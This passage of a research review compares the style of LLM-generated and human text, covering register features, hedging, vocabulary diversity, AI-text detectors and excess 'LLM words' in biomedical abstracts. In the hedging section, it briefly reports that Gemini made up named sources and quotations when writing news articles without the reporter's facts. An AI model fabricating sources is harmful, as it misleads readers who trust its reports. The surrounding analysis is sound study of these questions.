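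The overall score is the length of the vector of six values, B = √(b₁² + … + b₆²). If a model's continuations differed from the human ones by 2 points on one dimension, with a standard error of 0.1, the value for that dimension would be 20. A low score means the model's average style is close to that of the human continuations.

The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored best in English, with a shift about as small as the one between two halves of a human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well. Most models moved texts from an involved, conversational style towards an informational one, and all moved them towards explicit reference, which identifies people and things outright instead of relying on the reader to know the situation. In one memoir about the word *hope*, Llama continued much as the author had, while GPT-4.5 used strings of adjectives,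 as in "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope". Newer or larger models were not reliably better, and the randomness setting used in generation had no systematic effect.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain text-completion mode and its chat version differed mainly in fiction, and barely in press and academic texts. That fits HC3, where Wikipedia's formal prose was the hardest to tell from ChatGPT's. The completion mode is only a partial stand-in for a base model, because OpenAI had tuned it too. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own style under a one-sentence instruction. So the assistant style depends on the prompt as well as on the model's training.

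The best model in Czech scored about 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher. The comparison is rough because Biber's method has eight dimensions in Czech, which makes the vector longer, and because the standard error shrinks as a corpus grows, which raises the scores. Still, the models probably do imitate style better in English, since several could not produce usable Czech at all.

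### Does a long opening help too much?

Nieth and colleagues, who found a gap between human and LLM text in all five registers they compared, object to continuation prompts. Five hundred words of human text already contain the grammatical patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. They think this mostly tests what the model learned in pretraining, so their own prompts describe the situation instead.

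They then ask whether the human texts and the model's texts could plausibly have come from one population. Each text becomes a list of 67 feature rates, and a function *k* measures how similar two such lists are. The distance between human texts *x* and model texts *y*, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two groups are alike, texts are as similar across the groups as within them, and the distance between the groups is close to zero. To find out how close to expect, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts and measured the distance between them.

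In their creative-writing task, the researchers began every reply with the phrase "Certainly, here is my answer:". This assistant-like opening may have pulled the stories that followed away from the style of a writing forum. The two methods are best read together, because a long opening gives the model the most help, making the remaining gap a cautious estimate, while a described situation is closer to how people actually use chatbots.

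Rewriting keeps the topic more constant than either method. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), LLMs revised essays that people had written. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased the share of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. GPT-4o's continuations in HAP-E differed from the human ones in the same direction, with 50% more attributive adjectives and 38% fewer first-person pronouns.

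### Denser prose in newer models

The models in HAP-E date from 2024. Clark and colleagues, who found that nine recent models use more rare word sequences than people, also counted several constructions that psychologists have linked to difficult reading. All nine used more inanimate subjects than people did with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the rule swallows the exception". In conversation, most also used more stacked nouns ("school phone policy review") and more object relative clauses without *that* ("the rule the school dropped"). Object relative clauses with *that* ("the rule that the school dropped") were less common than in paraphrases. The instruction-tuned models of 2024 already used these clauses at 56% to 66% of the human rate.

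The Olmo 3 models add one more stage to the Llama comparison. They come as a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, which was trained further on problems with checkable answers. The drop in rare word sequences after translation into Japanese and back grew at each stage, and in the reasoning model it was as large as in the strongest commercial models.

The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards short correct answers, and that models therefore learn to pack information tightly. They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by training it to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. Both "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" counted as correct, but the model lost λ points of reward for every token. A second penalty, with strength β, discouraged it from drifting away from its original behaviour.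 In theory, the best policy under both penalties satisfies

log(short / long) after training = log(short / long) before training + λΔ / β

where *short* and *long* are the probabilities of the two versions and Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and one token saved, the right-hand term is 2.5, which multiplies the odds of the short version by about 12.

Without the second penalty, any length penalty made the model choose the short version almost every time. With no length penalty, the preference for the short version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random start. The preference also spread to phrases that the training had not covered, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of four unrelated constructions tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the second penalty.

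The experiment shows that a penalty on length can change a model's grammar without any instruction about style. It doesn't show that the commercial models acquired their grammar this way, which outsiders can't check. The trend can also reverse between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these measures. A detector trained to expect dense prose from one version could be out of date by the next.

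### One newspaper, many writers

All these comparisons set a model against a pool of human texts, whose writers also differ from one another. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, kept to a single register and publication. They compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024 with texts that six older models had written from the headline and the first three words. The data came from an earlier study, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, which found that the models' sentences clustered between 10 and 30 tokens, while human sentences varied more in length.

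Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed every sentence with a hand-built grammar of English that recognises 298 sentence constructions and over a thousand types of word. They compared how often each source used each one. All the sources were at least 98% similar, on a scale where 100% means identical proportions. Still, the models clustered tightly, apart from the human texts, and the *Times* writers were closer to the *Wall Street Journal* than to Wikipedia. After correcting for the large number of tests, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in any single construction, but they had only nine datasets to compare.

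Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared twelve *Times* writers individually. The writers differed more from one another than from the models, and the models hardly differed from each other. They suggest that an LLM's grammar is like an average of many human writers. Sample size could explain part of this pattern. Some of the writers had only a little over 100 sentences, while each model had at least 27,000. If the researchers used all of the models' text, two small human samples would look further apart than a small human sample and a large model sample, even if everyone wrote alike, because small samples are noisier.

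Together, the *Times* writers used roughly twice as many different words as any one model. But when the researchers pooled the six models and drew the same kind of sample, the models had the wider vocabulary. Comparisons with a single model, such as HC3's, may therefore exaggerate how varied human vocabulary is.

Human writing can also become more like LLM writing. Colando and colleagues collected 1,619 data-analysis reports from one undergraduate statistics course between 2021 and 2025. Students chose from the same four datasets throughout, so the range of subjects stayed constant. The researchers compared the reports with the academic part of HAP-E, to which they added continuations by GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After chatbots became common, the students' style grew more like the models', especially in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introductions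 and conclusions. Their writing also became more like that of published statisticians, so although LLM use is the obvious explanation, a rise in formal grammar alone doesn't show whether a student used a chatbot or learned the conventions of the field.

### Which features carry over

Many features depend on the model and the register, so it matters which ones still distinguish human from LLM text when both change. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) measured 284 features, including grammar, emotion words, named entities and readability. They used *MAGE*'s ten sources but kept only the continuations, and they added three newer models to the original 27. Their detector was a support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives each feature a weight.

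On familiar sources and models, the classifier using simple linguistic features had an average F1 of 0.832 across the human and machine classes. Longformer, a neural network that takes the full texts as input and did best in *MAGE*, had 0.907. On four new kinds of text, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 generating the machine texts, the classifier's score fell only to 0.811, while Longformer's fell to 0.703.

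The detector generally did worse on model families and text sources left out of its training. When the researchers left out one family of models, the average F1 on that family was 0.624, compared with 0.741 when the detector trained on it. For the EleutherAI models, F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.527. Leaving out one source of text lowered the average from 0.903 to 0.800. The drop was much larger for short stories from one collection (0.931 to 0.698), and there was none for scientific writing. With both the model family and the source left out, F1 was 0.602 although AUROC was still 0.951. *MAGE*'s out-of-domain test showed the same mismatch.

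To see which features mattered, El Attar and colleagues retrained the detector without each of eleven feature groups in turn. Only removing lexical richness, a group of three measures of vocabulary variety, consistently hurt performance on unseen model families. Lexical richness was also the most consistent group across sources. The other groups, including grammar, varied in usefulness with the model and the kind of text.

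That result needs some caution. Some of the signal could come from a difference in length between human and machine texts, because the simplest measure of richness, like density in HC3, falls as a text gets longer. Most of the 30 models also date from 2023 or earlier. The models were given only 30 words of human text to continue, a much smaller sample of the register than the models in HAP-E received.

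Deliberate fine-tuning, or further training on chosen texts, can also largely remove stable features. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) counted Biber features in human and LLM-written tweets and found systematic differences, though not the same ones as in HAP-E, probably because tweets are a different register. When they fine-tuned the models on human tweets, the differences shrank dramatically. Instruction tuning seems to give models a default style that further training on the right kind of text can largely replace, so a detector that relies on that style would miss many of the texts written by a model fine-tuned this way.

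## Hedging and vocabulary range: markers that change direction

Researchers have found conflicting evidence for readers' common impression that LLM prose is cautious and its vocabulary narrow. In some comparisons the machine texts contain more cautious wording than the human ones, and in others far less. Results for vocabulary range also differ in direction. A detector that uses either feature has to treat it as a sign of human or machine authorship, so it matters whether the direction of the difference comes from authorship or from the choice of texts.

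### What researchers count as a hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, explain that writers hedge because they are unsure, or because a flat statement might put readers off. Four kinds of hedge are important here:

- Modal verbs, such as *may*, *could* and *would*, present something as possible or hypothetical.
- Epistemic verbs, such as *seem* and *appear*, present a claim as an impression. The adverbs *perhaps* and *probably* do similar work.
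- Downtoners, such as *almost* and *barely*, reduce the strength of the word they modify.
- Stock cautions, such as "this remains an open question", admit doubt in general terms without giving a reason for it.

Research groups count different words as hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes *seem*, *might*, *may* and *perhaps*, and ignores any match with a negation in the three words before it. The list leaves out *would*, *often* and all downtoners, which Jiang and Hyland include. They also checked every match by hand and dropped uses such as *may* for permission. They class *must* as a booster, a word that strengthens a claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, counts *must* with *might* and *could* because *must* can mark an inference from evidence.

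### Student essays and peer reviews

The most detailed evidence that people hedge more than LLMs comes from Jiang and Hyland, who compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, write on the same topics, including fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the EU. The students used almost three times as many hedges per 1,000 words as ChatGPT. The table gives the raw counts, with rates per 1,000 words in brackets.

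| Hedge | Student essays | ChatGPT essays |
|---|---|---|
| *would* | 599 (7.67) | 18 (0.25) |
| *could* | 225 (2.88) | 111 (1.52) |
| *may* | 196 (2.51) | 95 (1.30) |
| *might* | 23 (0.29) | 24 (0.33) |
| *perhaps* | 32 (0.41) | 4 (0.05) |
| *often* | 49 (0.63) | 125 (1.72) |
| *almost* | 28 (0.36) | 3 (0.04) |
| All hedges | 1,659 (21.25) | 543 (7.46) |

*Would* accounts for more than half of the gap. Without it, the students' rate falls to 13.6 and ChatGPT's to 7.2. With the shorter list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the students' rate would be only about twice ChatGPT's, judging by the most frequent forms. The students and ChatGPT used *might* at about the same rate, and ChatGPT used *often* nearly three times as much as the students did.

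The subject matter may explain part of the difference in *would*. A student who argues about a ban on boxing has to discuss what would happen if Parliament passed one. The prompt that Jiang and Hyland quote asks only for persuasive essays on transport, so the model could describe the present. Checking each match by hand should have removed some plain hypotheticals, but hypotheticals and hedges are hard to tell apart.

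GPT-4's essays had fewer hedges than the students' essays but also less than a third as many boosters, such as *clearly* and *of course*, so they were not more emphatic. The students may be unusual, since they used more markers of opinion and certainty than Hyland and Jiang had earlier found in published research articles, while ChatGPT used fewer. Jiang and Hyland suggest that the students' inexperience may have led them to overuse these markers.

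Jiang and Hyland's *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025) also found fewer hedges in ChatGPT's essays. But *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*, which brings their work together, reports that all five of their studies use the same 290 essays, so they count as one piece of evidence. The prompt cast ChatGPT as an expert in academic writing according to *Taking a stance*, but as a competent university student according to *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*. Both versions ask for a persuasive style, which probably discourages hedging.

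Fredrick and Craven (2025), in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*, summarise a 2024 study by Mizumoto and colleagues of 263 essays, some by Japanese university students and some by ChatGPT. The students also used more modal verbs and more markers of certainty and doubt. In their survey, Terčon and Dobrovoljc list *would*, *might* and *could* among the words that are rarer in machine text. Research articles seem to differ less. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* found hedges common in both sets of articles, as the conventions of academic writing would suggest.

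The most lopsided count comes from peer reviews of scientific papers. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) extracted patterns that detectors respond to and had an LLM describe each one. The human reviews came from two machine-learning conferences, and each had a machine-written counterpart. One pattern, *seem* or *seems* used to express an opinion, occurred in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 machine reviews. Another, the word *potential*, was more common in machine reviews, occurring in 92,929 of them and 15,012 human reviews.

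These figures count reviews in which a pattern was active, so they don't show how often a reviewer used the word. The descriptions can also be too broad. When the researchers informally checked some of them, about half covered cases where the pattern was not active. The gap for *seem* is 53 to 1, so neither problem is likely to reverse it.

*Potential* is only sometimes a hedge. "A potential flaw" stops short of asserting a flaw, but "this method has great potential" is praise. When it is a hedge, as in "potential limitations", it softens the criticism without mentioning anyone's opinion, whereas a reviewer who writes that a proof "seems wrong" is softening a personal judgement. The same audit found *I* at the start of a sentence or after punctuation in 78,205 human reviews but only 10,209 machine reviews.

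### Downtoners, stock cautions and GPT's news articles

Evidence that LLMs hedge more comes from other kinds of hedge. In the HAP-E corpus, GPT-4o used more downtoners than people did, while the instruction-tuned Llama models used fewer. Jiang and Hyland found that the earlier GPT-4 also used fewer than people did. They write that downtoners were absent from its essays, although their counts include three uses of *almost* and one each of *fairly* and *somewhat*.

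Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from performed ones. A genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of possibility, as in "some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory". A performed marker sounds uncertain but does neither. The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts, and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote on questions taken from the experts' topics.

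Whether the models hedge more than people depends on the kind of hedge and on which people they are compared with. The models' essays contained 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate for experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). For genuine markers, the models' rate (0.242) fell between those of the experts (0.283) and the non-experts (0.182). With both kinds combined, the models' rate is only slightly above the experts' but about 50% higher than the non-experts'.

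The choice of formula matters as well. Bakhshi combines the rate of genuine markers, *g*, and the rate of performed markers, *p*, in one score:

γ = g / (p + 1)

The experts score 0.27, the models 0.22 and the non-experts 0.17. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it is so much larger than any value of *p* that the score mostly reflects *g*. Dividing the average rates directly gives 5.0 genuine markers per performed one for experts, 3.1 for non-experts and 2.1 for the models, which puts the models last instead of second.

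The prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks that this raised the number of genuine markers and held down the performed ones. It could just as well have raised both, because a model that is told to discuss uncertainty but has no particular evidence to cite may use stock phrases. The same instruction may help explain why 24% of the models' essays left the question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts' and 8% of the non-experts'. An LLM could do all the marking, and Bakhshi did not formally test how well its marking agreed with people's.

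LLMs also treat hedging as a sign of machine writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked recent models whether a person or an LLM had written a text, and why. The models gave hedged assertions as one reason for choosing an LLM. When asked which company's model had produced a machine-written text, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon linked hedged claims to GPT's news articles, and Opus 5.5 also linked them to GPT's opinion pieces.

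Models gave these reasons, and nobody counted the hedges they refer to. The models may also have picked up the idea from published descriptions of LLM prose. The association with GPT also rests on a comparison between companies. A cue entered a company's profile only if it came up in at least 25% of that company's texts of one kind, and clearly more often than for any other company. A company's texts can therefore stand out for hedging and still hedge less than those of human journalists.

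The news task may have encouraged hedging, because the models received only an article's topic and length and had none of the reporter's facts. According to the profiles, GPT pointed out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, while Gemini made up named sources and quotations. A GPT model with a reporter's notes might have had much less reason to hedge.

### Why the studies disagree

Separating hedges that express a personal judgement from impersonal ones removes much of the conflict. People used *seem*, *perhaps* and *in my opinion* more, while the models used *often*, *potential* and stock cautions more. Jiang and Hyland found 250 first-person references to the writer in the students' essays and six in ChatGPT's, and a writer who rarely refers to themselves has little use for *in my opinion*. Modal verbs and downtoners don't fit this division neatly, and they are the hedges for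 which the direction of the difference varies most.

Genre explains some of the remaining variation. Essays and reviews call for opinions, so people use many personal hedges in them. In research articles, convention requires all writers to hedge. In news, a human reporter can attribute a doubtful claim to a source, but a model without sources has to hedge, invent or stay vague.

The prompts also gave opposing instructions. GPT-4 was told to be persuasive, while the four models in Bakhshi's study were told to address uncertainty. Neither study tried the opposite instruction, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the three years of model development between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1.

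GPT-4o and Llama continued the same openings in HAP-E, so the differences between their texts come from the models. Bakhshi found no significant difference among the four newer models on the study's overall scores, but the study had only 12 essays from Gemini and 13 from Claude and could easily have missed one.

It is still unclear why training pushed GPT-4o and Llama in opposite directions on downtoners, or what a hedge in machine text reflects. When people write *probably*, they signal how firmly they commit to a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which such words did not reliably match a model's internal confidence. If hedging in LLMs is largely stylistic, a new round of training could change it without changing what the model knows. A detector that counted hedges would then need new weights for each model as well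 as for each genre.

### How to measure vocabulary range

Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Take this ten-word text:

*the ban began and the ban ended and parents cheered*

A ten-word text with seven distinct words has a type-token ratio (TTR) of 0.7. If the writer repeats the whole text, it has 20 words but still only seven distinct ones, so the TTR drops to 0.35. TTR therefore gives longer texts lower scores, as density did in HC3.

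The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) largely avoids this by calculating the TTR of every stretch of a fixed length and averaging the results. Researchers often use stretches of 50 words, but this example uses five. The first stretch, *the ban began and the*, has four distinct words and a TTR of 0.8. The six stretches in the text have TTRs of 0.8, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. The repeated text has 16 stretches, whose TTRs average 0.925. MATTR therefore hardly changes with length, but it also doesn't show that the second half repeats the first.

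Both measures apply to single texts, whereas the density figure for HC3 is based on the number of distinct words in all the answers combined. A model that varied its words within each essay but used much the same words in every essay could score well on single texts and badly on the pooled measure.

### The people on the other side

Terčon and Dobrovoljc report that studies found machine text less diverse "almost universally", with two exceptions. Fredrick and Craven found ChatGPT's text more diverse than students' writing. They compared 50 essays by non-native English speakers at a university in the United Arab Emirates with essays by GPT-4 Turbo on the same prompts. They told ChatGPT to match the students' average length, so TTR is a reasonable measure here. ChatGPT scored 118 and the students 66.56 on MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs before its TTR falls to a set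 level.

The students wrote in a classroom and in a second language, with ten minutes to plan and 30 to write. These conditions would favour familiar, repeated words. The Reddit users who wrote most of HC3's human answers chose when to write and what to write about.

| Human writers | Model | Measure | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Reddit users (HC3) | ChatGPT, early 2023 | distinct words per 100, all answers pooled | 2.33 | 1.41 |
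| Students in the UAE (Fredrick and Craven) | GPT-4 Turbo | TTR | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| British students (Jiang and Hyland) | GPT-4 | distinct words per 100, all essays pooled | 8.9 | 9.8 |

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites Fredrick and Craven alongside Terčon and Dobrovoljc as evidence that the direction changes with the human control group. These two sources alone can't establish that, because the models also differ. Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey mostly covers GPT-3.5, while Fredrick and Craven studied GPT-4 Turbo.

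A better test compares results from the same model family. Mizumoto and colleagues found that ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote more varied English than Japanese learners did. In HC3, ChatGPT answers from the same family had a narrower vocabulary than the human answers. Since the model is roughly constant, the reversal probably comes from differences in the human writers, the task and the measure.

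Weak English in the human group does not explain everything. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) recruited 240 adults online, half of them native speakers, with education ranging from high school to a doctorate. Each answered the same question from a 2006–07 English test about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. Four ChatGPT models answered it 30 times each.

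The researchers treated all forms of a word as one and calculated MATTR over 50-word stretches. The eight human groups averaged between 38.3 and 38.7 distinct words per stretch, while GPT-3.5 averaged 41.3, GPT-4 41.5, GPT-4.5 44.2 and o4-mini 45.0. Native speakers with a doctorate averaged almost the same as second-language writers who had finished only high school. The human writers also repeated a word within 20 words of its last use roughly two to three times as often as the models did.

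A classifier given four measures of vocabulary diversity that don't depend on length correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays as human or machine. This is strong evidence that the two differ on this one task, but the task may have lowered the human scores. The question required no specialist knowledge, and Kendro and colleagues note that participants received a flat fee and may have hurried. Novelists or journalists writing for publication might well score higher.

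The newer models were further from the human writers than the older ones. This fits the rare word sequences that Clark and colleagues found in 2026 models. Kendro and colleagues also note that in earlier comparisons, older models often had less diverse vocabularies than people, while newer models often had more diverse ones. In one study of personal narratives, GPT-3.5's vocabulary was less diverse than the human writers' and GPT-4's was more diverse. Two studies can therefore find opposite results because they used different models, different human writers or both.

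In El Attar and colleagues' tests, mostly on older models, lexical richness was the most dependable group of features. But if a detector is retrained on each dataset, a feature can be useful in all of them even when it indicates a human in some and a machine in others. This becomes a problem when the detector is used on new texts without retraining. If the machine texts in its training data had the narrower vocabulary, it would treat repetition as a sign of a machine. Among the essays from the UAE, it would then be most likely to wrongly flag those by students writing in a second language under time pressure.

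## Excess words in scientific papers: separating topic from style

The comparisons so far used texts that researchers had LLMs write, so the results depend on the researchers' choice of models and prompts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided that choice by comparing published abstracts with those from earlier years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a sudden change in scientists' vocabulary after that date could come from LLMs. It could also come from new subjects, such as a new disease or research method.

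The researchers borrowed their approach from studies of excess mortality, which count how many more people died during an epidemic than earlier years would predict. Excess vocabulary is the set of words that appear much more often than their earlier frequency would predict.

### Predicting how often a word should appear

Kobak and colleagues used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A word's frequency in a given year, *p*, is the share of that year's abstracts that contain it at least once. To predict the frequency in 2024, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 by two more years:

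q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

They left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected it. For a word in decline, the second term is zero, so the expected frequency *q* stays at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess small. They then compared the real frequency with the expected one in two ways:

excess ratio r = p / q

excess gap δ = p − q

Suppose a word appears in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021, 2.2% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. Its expected frequency for 2024 is 2.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.6%, so its ratio is 3 and its gap is 5.2 percentage points.

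The ratio highlights increases in rare words, while the gap highlights increases in common ones. A word that rises from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 points, while a word that rises from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. In 2024, *delves* had a ratio of 28 and *underscores* had a ratio of 13.8. The largest gaps were for more common words, such as *potential* (5.2 points), *findings* (4.1) and *crucial* (3.7).

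Comparing years also picks up changes in how a database stores its texts. Some journals began adding strings such as "How to cite this article" to their abstracts, which made the words in those strings look like excess vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues removed such strings from 286,744 abstracts. A single journal can also create an excess word. According to the study's 2024 preprint, *mitogenome* qualified as one in 2016, mostly because of the journal *Mitochondrial DNA*.

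### Covid words and ChatGPT words

The researchers counted a word as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio was above a limit that depended on how common the word was. Across 2013 to 2024, 900 different words qualified. The researchers then sorted these by hand into content words, such as *masks* and *convolutional*, and style words, such as *intricate* and *notably*, and left a few ambiguous ones unlabelled. They did this without seeing the year in which each word had qualified, so that they would not be inclined to label the 2024 words as style. (By then they surely knew some of ChatGPT's favourite words anyway, but few people would call *delves* a content word.)

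Before the pandemic, excess words mostly followed outbreaks and research trends. *Ebola* had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and *zika* 40.4 in 2017, but no word had a gap above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. The two later peaks were much larger and of different kinds.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess words | 190 | 454 |
| Excess words, with forms such as *delve* and *delves* merged | 180 | 343 |
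| Main kind | content words, mostly nouns | style words, mostly verbs |
| Examples | *covid*, *pandemic* | *delves*, *showcasing* |
| Gap for a group of words | 6.9 points (four Covid words) | 13.5 points (average of two groups of style words) |

Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research subject could explain a rise in *remdesivir*, but it is hard to think of one that would make hundreds of unrelated verbs and adjectives more common at once across biomedicine. Even Covid, the largest change of subject in the period, affected fewer words.

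Word substitution doesn't fully explain the rise either. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) tested whether *delve* had simply replaced words such as *investigate* and *examine*, and found that synonyms tended to rise together. *Crucial* and several near-synonyms all became more common at about the same time, although *important* followed a more complicated path.

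Sorting words by hand into topic and style works less well when a word has more than one use. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 published marker words through 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Tapestry*, one of GPT-4o's most overused words in HAP-E, was most common in 1995, when researchers were writing about a recommendation system called Tapestry. Anyone who reuses a list of style words in a new field has to check that its words are still style words there.

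### From excess words to a share of papers

If LLMs are the reason more abstracts contain *potential* than expected, then at least as many abstracts as the excess must have gone through an LLM. The excess for *potential* therefore implies that LLMs were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024. This is a minimum because some LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway.

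To raise the minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a group of ten common words (*across, additionally, comprehensive, crucial, enhancing, exhibited, insights, notably, particularly* and *within*) had a gap of 13.4. They averaged the two to estimate that authors used LLMs for at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The groups have no words in common but gave similar results, so the estimate probably does not depend on a few odd words. Both gaps rely on the same kind of projection, though, so an error in that method would affect both.

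Some of the researchers have since raised the estimate, in Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Let β be the share of papers written with an LLM's help and *m* the frequency of a word in those papers. The observed frequency is then a mixture of the two kinds of paper:

p = (1 − β)q + βm

Solving for β gives

β = (p − q) / (m − q)

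Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't be larger than 1, so β must be at least (p − q) / (1 − q). For example, *these* appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 (p), against an expected 33% (q). The 17-point gap alone implies that LLMs had a part in at least 17% of abstracts. Dividing the gap by the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word raises the minimum to 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

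Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for a group of words so large that almost every LLM-assisted paper would contain at least one. In that case *m* is close to 1, and the minimum is close to β. In 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, they estimated LLM use in 31% of abstracts for 2024 and 68% for December 2025. For the main text from introduction to discussion, the estimates were 52% and 89%. Longer texts give authors more chances to use an LLM and the LLM more chances to use a marker word, so the researchers also compared random 255-word passages. In December 2025, the estimates for these passages were 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

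With larger groups of marker words, the estimate of LLM use is more sensitive to errors in the expected frequency. In 2022, 83% of the full papers already contained at least one of a set of 251 marker words, and in 2025, 95% did. If the expected figure for 2025 is 84%, the estimate is 0.11 / 0.16, or 69%. If it is 88%, the estimate falls to 0.07 / 0.12, or 58%.

The researchers tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation assumed that people's own word choices stayed the same after LLMs arrived, so it could not test that assumption, the one most likely to fail. Surveys give some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing, though this is a share of people, not papers.

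### Countries and publishers

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler extended the search to 7.3 million full articles published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. Siler looked for words that had become sharply more common after 2022 and excluded those tied to new topics, such as *mpox* and *deepfakes*. Siler then scored each article by how often it used the remaining 228 words. By this measure, 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025.

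Holzwarth and colleagues consider even 57% too low. Siler's method compares the distribution of marker-word rates across articles before and after 2022, and attributes to LLMs only the part of the later distribution that doesn't overlap with the earlier one. If an author used an LLM but kept few marker words, the article would fall within the pre-2022 range and count as unassisted.

The studies agree better on where marker words are most common. Siler found that a country's economic development and how close its main language is to English were key predictors. Rates were higher at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and higher at MDPI and Frontiers than at Elsevier and PLoS. Kobak and colleagues had found gaps of about 5 points in the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Their gaps were 21 points for MDPI's journals, 20 for Frontiers,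 and 7 for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined.

These differences may overstate how much LLM use varies. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. Changes in writing habits also appear sooner in journals that publish quickly. Subject contributes too. Computational fields had a gap of about 20 percentage points, and MDPI's journal *Sensors*, which often publishes computational work, had one of 25.

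Use of the marker words also differed between countries before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, 92% of full papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of Holzwarth and colleagues' 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. Many of the words, such as *exacerbating* and *invaluable*, are uncommon, and fluent writers are more likely to know them. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. In 2022, a rule that labelled any paper with one of these words as LLM-assisted would have wrongly flagged most papers from both groups, and a larger share of those from mainly English-speaking countries.

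### When ChatGPT is also the subject

Topic is harder to separate from style when people are writing about AI itself. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) studied 56,878 essays from a free online course on the ethics of AI, comparing those from before ChatGPT's release with those submitted at least a year after it. The essay questions stayed the same. The table shows how much the average frequency of some terms changed.

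| Term | Later frequency as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| *foster* | 10.8 |
| *delve* | 10.5 |
| *crucial* | 7.6 |
| *important* | 0.8 (not statistically significant) |
| *generative AI* | 53.5 |
| *transparency* | 4.4 |
| *intellectual property* | 3.4 |
| *copyright* | 1.05 |
| *recommendation system* | 4.1 |
| *recommender system* | 0.15 |

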